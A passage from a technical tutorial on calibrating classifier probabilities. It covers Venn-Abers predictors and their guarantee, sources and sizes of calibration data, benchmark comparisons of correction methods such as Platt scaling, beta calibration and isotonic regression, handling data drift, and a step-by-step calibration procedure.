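For a new score of 0.65 in the example, the first fit has the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, **0**, 1, 1, with the new case in bold. Cases 3 and 4 merge into a group at 1/2. Cases 5 and 6 and the new case merge into a group at 1/3, which is below 1/2, so the two groups merge as well. The merged group has two positives out of five cases, so p0 = 0.4. In the second fit, the new case is a positive followed only by positives, so it doesn't merge with a lower group and p1 = 1.

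Most users want one number. Vovk and Petej derive it by asking how much a single prediction p would lose against the member of the pair that matches the outcome. If the case turns out negative, the extra log loss compared with p0 is log((1 − p0)/(1 − p)). If it turns out positive, the extra loss compared with p1 is log(p1/p). The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, which gives

p = p1 / (1 − p0 + p1).

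If a Venn-Abers predictor gives p0 = 0.4 and p1 = 1, the single probability that minimizes the worst-case extra log loss is p1/(1 − p0 + p1) = 1/1.6 = 0.625. The extra loss is then 0.47 whether the true label is 0 or 1. The same argument for the Brier score gives p1 + p0²/2 − p1²/2, which is 0.58 here.

| New score | Isotonic regression, interpolated | p0 | p1 | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
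| 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.625 |
| 0.85 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.75 |

The merged value is never 0 or 1, so the log loss stays finite. Vovk and colleagues show that it lies between 1/(N₋ + 2) and 1 − 1/(N₊ + 2), where N₋ and N₊ are the numbers of negative and positive calibration cases. Platt's softened targets impose the same limits on his sigmoid.

### What the validity guarantee covers

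The theorem is about one member of the pair. Let M be p1 if the new case turns out to be positive and p0 if it turns out to be negative. Then, exactly and for any sample size,

P(Y = 1 | M) = M.

If the case at 0.65 in the example turns out to be negative, the first fit is isotonic regression on nine real cases, and it contains a group of five with two positives. If all arrival orders of the nine cases are equally likely, each of the five is equally likely to have been the last. So a last case from this group is positive with probability 2/5, which is the group's value.

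The proof requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, as it is for independent draws from one population. It also requires that the classifier was not trained on the calibration cases. The guarantee fails if the new patients come from a different hospital with a different mix of cases, if the calibration set contains several scans of some patients, or if someone has removed some of its negatives. The proof doesn't require a good classifier or a true frequency that rises with the score.

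The guarantee is still weaker than it sounds, because nobody knows which member of the pair is M until the outcome is known. A pair of 0 and 1 always satisfies the theorem but is useless, and van der Laan and Alaa point out that the same construction with one case per bin produces this pair.

The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets. Suppose a classifier gives every case the same score, half of all cases are positive, and the calibration set has 42 positives out of 100. A count at least 8 away from 50 occurs about 13% of the time. The pair is then 42/101 and 43/101, or 0.416 and 0.426, well below the true frequency of 0.5. The theorem still holds. M equals 42/101 when the calibration set has 42 positives and the next case is negative, or when it has 41 positives and the next case is positive. Over many repetitions these occur in the ratio 59 to 42, so 42 out of 101 such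 cases are positive.

For this reason the pair is not a confidence interval for the true frequency. In a stable group of 100 calibration cases, the two values differ by about 0.01, while the standard error of the group's frequency can be 0.05. Vovk and Petej argue that the gap between the values is useful information about uncertainty. A wide gap is a sign that few cases support the prediction, but a narrow gap is much weaker evidence that the prediction is right. For a single calibration set, van der Laan and Alaa show only that each of the two fits approaches calibration as the set grows. Gupta and Ramdas's result for histogram binning holds for the given calibration set with a stated probability, but it allows an error of ε.

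The merged value has no guarantee at all.

### Cheaper versions and their results

In Vovk and Petej's original procedure, the new case also joins the training set, so the classifier has to train twice for every prediction. They also tried a simplified version that trains once and calibrates on the training cases, but it can break the guarantee badly. For example, a classifier could give its training cases scores of 0 or 1 and every new case a score of 2. If the positive rate is one-third among training cases scored 0 and two-thirds among those scored 1, the pair of probabilities for every new case is about 0.67 and 1, even though only half of the new cases are positive.

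The procedure described above is the later inductive version by Vovk and colleagues, which holds out a calibration set. It keeps the guarantee and requires little more computation than sorting the scores once, after which each prediction is a quick lookup. A cross version rotates the held-out part through several folds and merges all the pairs with geometric means. It has no proof of validity, but it uses all the data for both training and calibration.

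In the 2012 experiments, either the full or the simplified Venn-Abers predictor gave the best log loss on eight of the nine datasets and the best Brier score on six. For each measure, uncorrected scores were best on the remaining datasets. Neither version significantly improved bagged trees, because averaging had already made their scores fairly good.

On the census data with 1,000 calibration cases, Venn-Abers predictors had slightly better Brier scores than plain isotonic regression. For bagged trees, the inductive version lowered the score from 0.1038 to 0.1031, and the cross version lowered it to 0.0998. Most of the improvement therefore came from rotating the folds, which could also be done with isotonic regression. Vovk and colleagues also credit the rotation for part of the gain. Every method gave very poor results when bagged trees were calibrated on their own training cases, as one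 would expect from trees that memorize their training labels.

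## How much calibration data is needed and which method to choose

Every calibration method learns from labelled cases, which should not come from the classifier's training set. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana point out that if a model ranks every negative training case below every positive one, a sigmoid fitted to those cases becomes a step from 0 to 1. A fully grown forest comes close to ranking its training cases this way. In the earlier example, training cases with a true probability of 0.3 score about 0.74 if they are positive and 0.11 if they are negative. Without Platt's softened targets, the fitted sigmoid jumps from 0 to 1 halfway between these scores, at about 0.43. New cases with the same true probability score around 0.3, so the recalibrated forest gives most of them a probability near 0, although 30% of them are positive.

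### Where the calibration cases come from

The simplest way to get calibration data is to hold out part of the training set, but this leaves less data for training the model. Suppose a model's Brier score is 0.010 above the best achievable, and this excess is proportional to 1/n, where n is the training set size. Holding out a fifth of the data raises the excess to 0.0125. That increase of 0.0025 is about two-thirds of the 0.0038 improvement from a perfect correction in the five-bin example. Holding out a third raises the excess by 0.005, which is more than the correction could recover.

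Someone who already holds out a validation set for tuning needs no extra data for calibration, because the same cases can serve both purposes, as Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana note. After a long search, however, the winning model has won partly by luck on those cases. It separates the classes there a little better than it would on new data, so the fitted correction comes out slightly too steep.

Cross-validation avoids losing training data to calibration, but the two versions described for Platt scaling each have a side effect. Averaging the corrected scores of several models leaves the averages slightly too close to the middle, as averaging calibrated trees does. Pooling the held-out scores to fit one correction and then retraining a single model on all the data produces a final model slightly better than the models used to fit the correction.

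Random forests produce held-out scores with almost no extra computation. Each tree's bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the training cases, so in a forest of 300 trees, about 110 were trained without any given case. The average of those trees' predictions is the case's out-of-bag score. A new case gets the average of all 300 trees, which is less noisy. With the tree variance and correlation used earlier (0.21 and 0.1), the out-of-bag score has about 5% more variance than the full forest's score, or 14% more in a forest of 100 trees. A correction fitted to out-of-bag scores therefore gives slightly underconfident probabilities, and growing more trees fixes most of this.

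Johansson, Löfström and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Venn Predictors Using Random Forests*, removed the mismatch because the Venn-Abers guarantee requires calibration cases and new cases to be treated the same way. For each new case, their method picks a training case at random, uses only the trees that did not train on it, and drops that training case from the calibration set. They compared this with using a separate calibration set, which took a third of the training data, on 22 two-class datasets. Out-of-bag calibration gave more accurate models and narrower probability intervals on every dataset, though setting aside less data for the separate calibration set might have reduced the difference.

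Boosting has no equivalent of out-of-bag scores, because each tree depends on the ones before it and so, indirectly, on every training case. Boosted trees and neural networks need a held-out split or cross-validation to get scores for calibration.

### How many cases

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana compared Platt scaling with isotonic regression on eight problems, using calibration sets of different sizes. On average, Platt scaling had a lower squared error when the calibration set had fewer than roughly 200 to 1,000 cases, with the threshold depending on the learning method. With 1,000 or more cases, isotonic regression was at least as good.

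A calculation shows why the crossover falls in that region. Take a model that is already calibrated, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that any correction can only do harm. Platt scaling on the log-odds, fitted to n cases, raises the expected Brier score by about 0.32/n. Isotonic regression raises it by about 0.19/n^(2/3), which shrinks more slowly. (Both are large-sample approximations, so the first row of the table is rough.)

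| Calibration cases | Cost of Platt scaling | Cost of isotonic regression | Sigmoid error at which isotonic regression wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0032 | 0.0090 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.0019 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.00003 | 0.0004 | 0.02 |

The last column shows how large the best-fitting sigmoid's typical error, in probability, must be before isotonic regression becomes the better choice. With 1,000 cases, the two methods break even when this error is 0.04, but with 100 cases the error has to be very large.

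Fitting a correction with k parameters to n calibration cases adds about k/(2n) to the log loss on new cases, which is 1/n for Platt scaling and 1.5/n for beta calibration. In the five-bin example, Platt scaling could lower the log loss by about 0.011, so it should help with more than about 90 calibration cases. If the possible reduction were only 0.001, more than about 1,000 cases would be needed.

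The fitted slope is also less precise with fewer cases. In the example it was 1.36, with a standard error of 0.08 from 1,000 cases. With 100 cases the standard error would be 0.26, which is too large to conclude with confidence that the model was underconfident.

When positives are rare, it is safer to judge a calibration set by the number of cases in the rarer class than by its total size. If 1% of cases are positive, a set of 1,000 has only ten positives. The overall level of the log-odds then has a standard error of about 0.32, so the corrected risks can easily be off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction.

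### CalArena: 1,791 experiments

CalArena, the largest comparison of correction methods, reports nearly 2,000 experiments. Each experiment pairs a dataset with a trained model and provides held-out scores for fitting the corrections and test scores for evaluating them. The models are frozen, so the corrections take no training data away from them. A method's win rate on an experiment is the share of other methods it beats on Brier score, and the uncorrected model is included as a method.

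| Group | Experiments | Win rate, untouched model | Win rate, best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical tabular models, two classes | 832 | about 0.5 | about 0.6 |
| Recent tabular models, two classes | 314 | below 0.5 | above 0.7 |
| Vision models, two classes | 13 | below 0.2 | above 0.8 |
| Classical tabular models, more classes | 520 | below 0.5 | nearly 0.7 |
| Vision models, more classes | 20 | below 0.2 | nearly 0.95 |

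The classical group includes logistic regression, forests and boosted trees, and the recent group consists of strong deep networks and pretrained models such as TabICL. On two-class problems, no calibration method reliably improved on the classical models' uncorrected probabilities. Almost any sensible correction helped vision models.

Win rates don't measure the size of a gain, so the table below gives the average reduction in Brier score for the two-class groups. A negative number means the correction made the scores worse.

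| Correction | Classical tabular | Recent tabular | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic scaling | 0.0036 | 0.0025 | 0.0321 |
| Beta calibration | 0.0034 | 0.0025 | 0.0317 |
| Platt scaling on log-odds | 0.0030 | 0.0025 | 0.0339 |
| Spline | 0.0035 | 0.0022 | 0.0285 |
| Venn-Abers | 0.0028 | 0.0016 | 0.0348 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.0023 | 0.0015 | 0.0302 |
| Platt scaling on probabilities | 0.0016 | 0.0005 | 0.0108 |
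| Histogram binning, equal counts | −0.0044 | −0.0030 | 0.0260 |

The gains on vision models are about ten times those on tabular models. Even the best tabular gain, 0.0036, has a 95% interval of ±0.0039, so it could be zero. Quadratic scaling (a logistic correction with an added squared term), Platt scaling on log-odds and beta calibration had the highest win rates averaged over the three groups, and the spline came fourth.

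The tabular results support the finding by Berta and colleagues that smooth corrections beat binned ones. Centred isotonic regression gained 0.0030 and 0.0021 on the two tabular groups, while the ordinary version gained 0.0023 and 0.0015. On the 13 vision experiments, the ordinary version did better, gaining 0.0302 against 0.0260, so smoothness doesn't fully explain the differences. A bigger problem for isotonic regression is that its predictions of exactly 0 and 1 raised the average log loss by 0.16, 0.03 and 0.23 in the three groups, although its Brier score improved in all of them.

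General-purpose learners did poorly as calibration methods. Berta and colleagues tried boosted trees that take the score as their only input. On classical tabular data, XGBoost had a lower win rate than the uncalibrated model. Limiting CatBoost's trees to a depth of three and forcing its output to rise with the score both helped.

With more than two classes, structured matrix scaling had the best average win rate. Fitting a separate spline for each class did about as well on problems with three classes but relatively worse as the number of classes grew. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the best method was a blend of the temperature-scaled scores, the original scores and a uniform distribution. Equal-count binning applied to each class separately lowered accuracy there by 74 percentage points.

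### Manokhin and Grønhaug: 21 classifiers on 30 tasks

Manokhin and Grønhaug measured the percentage change in log loss on 3,150 combinations of classifier, task and test fold. Venn-Abers lowered log loss by 14.2% on average, beta calibration by 13.7% and Platt scaling by 9.8%. Beta calibration helped most often, in 67% of cases, followed by Venn-Abers in 63% and Platt scaling in 49.8%. Isotonic regression slightly raised the average log loss.

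The averages hide large differences between classifiers. Correction usually helped linear discriminant analysis and hurt CatBoost. TabICL, CatBoost and the explainable boosting machine (a boosted model built from simple per-feature curves) all ranked better on log loss without correction. In Manokhin's follow-up analysis, Venn-Abers improved log loss in only 24% of folds for CatBoost, compared with 63% for LightGBM and 85% for XGBoost.

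### Why the two rankings disagree

In Manokhin and Grønhaug's study, Venn-Abers ranks first and Platt scaling does much worse. On CalArena's tabular data, Venn-Abers barely improves on the uncalibrated model, while Platt scaling on log-odds is among the best methods. Both studies use 30 two-class datasets from the TabArena collection, so different data can't be the main reason for the disagreement, at least for the recent tabular models.

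Part of the disagreement comes from the loss. CalArena ranks by Brier score, while Manokhin and Grønhaug's headline figures are for log loss, which favors methods that never output 0 or 1. On CalArena's classical tabular models, Venn-Abers is ninth of 20 by average Brier gain but fourth by log loss, where its gain of 0.016 beats beta calibration's 0.012 and Platt scaling's 0.011. The loss doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because Venn-Abers is behind both of those methods on either loss for the recent models, and Manokhin and Grønhaug also found it best on Brier score, with an average reduction of 4.1%.

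The way results are averaged matters more, because a mean percentage change gives great weight to a few classifiers with very poor scores. If a correction makes fifteen strong models 5% worse and improves one very poor model by 80%, the mean shows a slight improvement, but the win rate is one in sixteen. Manokhin and Grønhaug report that Venn-Abers had fewer extreme failures than the other methods and slightly more extreme successes, both of which raise a mean. Beta calibration comes first in their data if one counts successes instead, which is closer to CalArena's win rates.

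The mix of classifiers also contributes to this. Manokhin and Grønhaug ran untuned models and included naive Bayes and k-nearest neighbours, whose probabilities need a lot of correction, while CalArena uses tuned configurations of stronger models. Manokhin compared the two leading corrections, Venn-Abers and beta calibration, on the five classifiers that discriminate well but are poorly calibrated. Beta calibration cut log loss more on four of them and tied on the fifth, so the overall lead of Venn-Abers must come from the other sixteen classifiers.

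For Platt scaling, the most likely cause is the input to the sigmoid. Manokhin and Grønhaug write only that it takes the "uncalibrated score", which could be a probability or a log-odds. In CalArena's recent tabular group, the log-odds version lowered log loss by 0.0139, nearly as much as beta calibration (0.0143), while the probability version lowered it by only 0.0074. Manokhin and Grønhaug found a large gap between Platt scaling and beta calibration, as one would expect if they used probabilities.

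The smaller training set could explain why strong models got worse, but not the order of the methods, because every correction loses the same amount of data. Manokhin and Grønhaug compare a corrected model trained on part of the data with an uncorrected one trained on all of it, and they acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of correction from that of the smaller training set. CalArena avoids this problem by using frozen models, and its recent tabular models gained slightly from correction. Manokhin and Grønhaug's AUROC results for beta calibration allow a rough check. A rising beta curve doesn't change the ranking of cases, so any change in AUROC must come from the smaller training set. The average change was +0.06%, although AUROC fell more often than it rose. The smaller training set therefore did little harm on average, and some of the damage to strong models probably came from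 noise in the corrections.

Beta calibration does well in both studies however the results are aggregated, so it is the safest default for two-class tabular problems. Platt scaling on the log-odds is nearly as good and has one fewer parameter. Venn-Abers is a reasonable choice when a confident mistake would be very harmful, but it more than doubled the average time to compute predictions in Manokhin and Grønhaug's tests.

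### When the data change after calibration

Both benchmarks test corrections on cases from the same source as the calibration cases. In practice, the data drift, and how well a correction still works depends on what has changed.

The easiest change to handle is a new rate of positives. Suppose a hospital calibrates a model on patients of whom 20% have a disease, then uses it in a clinic where 10% do. If sick and healthy patients each look the same as before, every predicted log-odds is too high by log(0.25/0.111) = 0.81, and a score of 0.5 should now be 0.31. Refitting the intercept alone corrects this, and 200 newly labelled patients would estimate the shift with a standard error of about 0.24.

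A change in the mix of cases can break calibration even if every individual's true probability stays the same. The earlier tree, whose two leaves both score 25% but have positive rates of 15% and 35%, is calibrated while the leaves receive equal numbers of cases. If 80% of new cases fall in the first leaf, only 19% of all new cases are positive, but the tree still predicts 25%. A model with a large grouping loss is vulnerable to such changes, and no correction based on the score alone can remove that vulnerability.

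The third possibility is that the model itself becomes less accurate, as image classifiers do on damaged photographs. In the 2025 tests by Hekler and colleagues, temperature scaling left the EVA model worse calibrated than no correction at all on the most severely corrupted images. This can happen in a hypothetical case where an underconfident model scores 0.80 on images that it gets right 88% of the time, and temperature scaling raises the score to 0.88. If corruption then lowers accuracy to 80% without changing the scores, the uncorrected model happens to be perfectly calibrated and the corrected one is overconfident by 0.08. This is a good reason to measure calibration on the kind of data the model will be used on, but not to leave a known error uncorrected, since the next shift may be smaller or go the other way.

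### A procedure

1. **Set aside a final test set.** It should have the natural rate of positives, and all the cases from one patient or customer should go to the same side of the split. Nobody should look at it until the last step.

2. **Tune the model on log loss or the Brier score.** Accuracy and AUROC can stay flat while the probabilities get much worse. For a forest, the settings to search are leaf size, depth and mtry. With more than about 10,000 cases, it is worth comparing candidates by their loss after a simple correction, because a miscalibrated model that discriminates better may win.

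3. **Collect held-out scores.** Use out-of-bag scores for a forest and cross-validation for other models. A separate split makes sense when data are plentiful or training is expensive.

4. **Draw the reliability diagram with Wilson bars.** Try equal-width and equal-count bins, and compute the calibration slope and intercept with their standard errors. If the curve stays within its bars and the slope is close to 1, the model may need no correction.

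5. **Fit one correction that suits the amount of data.** Beta calibration or Platt scaling on the log-odds is the sensible first choice for two classes. Isotonic regression needs at least 1,000 cases and a clear sign that the smooth curves don't fit. Temperature scaling is the natural start for neural networks with many classes. Clip scores of exactly 0 and 1 before taking log-odds.

6. **Keep the correction only if the loss on held-out cases falls.** Fit it on some of the held-out scores and judge it on the rest, rotating the parts. For each case, subtract the loss after correction from the loss before, then compare the average difference with its standard error. In the five-bin example, Platt scaling gains 0.0033 with a standard error of 0.0011 on 1,000 cases. The Brier score itself has a standard error of about 0.006, so comparing two separate Brier scores without pairing the cases would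 hide the gain. With 200 cases the standard error of the difference is 0.0024, and the sensible decision is to wait for more data.

7. **Check the finished model on the test set, then on fresh cases after deployment.** Draw the diagram again and recompute the loss both times. If the new curve has shifted to one side of the diagonal, refit the intercept. If the slope has changed too, refit the whole correction on recent cases, and if AUROC has dropped, retrain the model.
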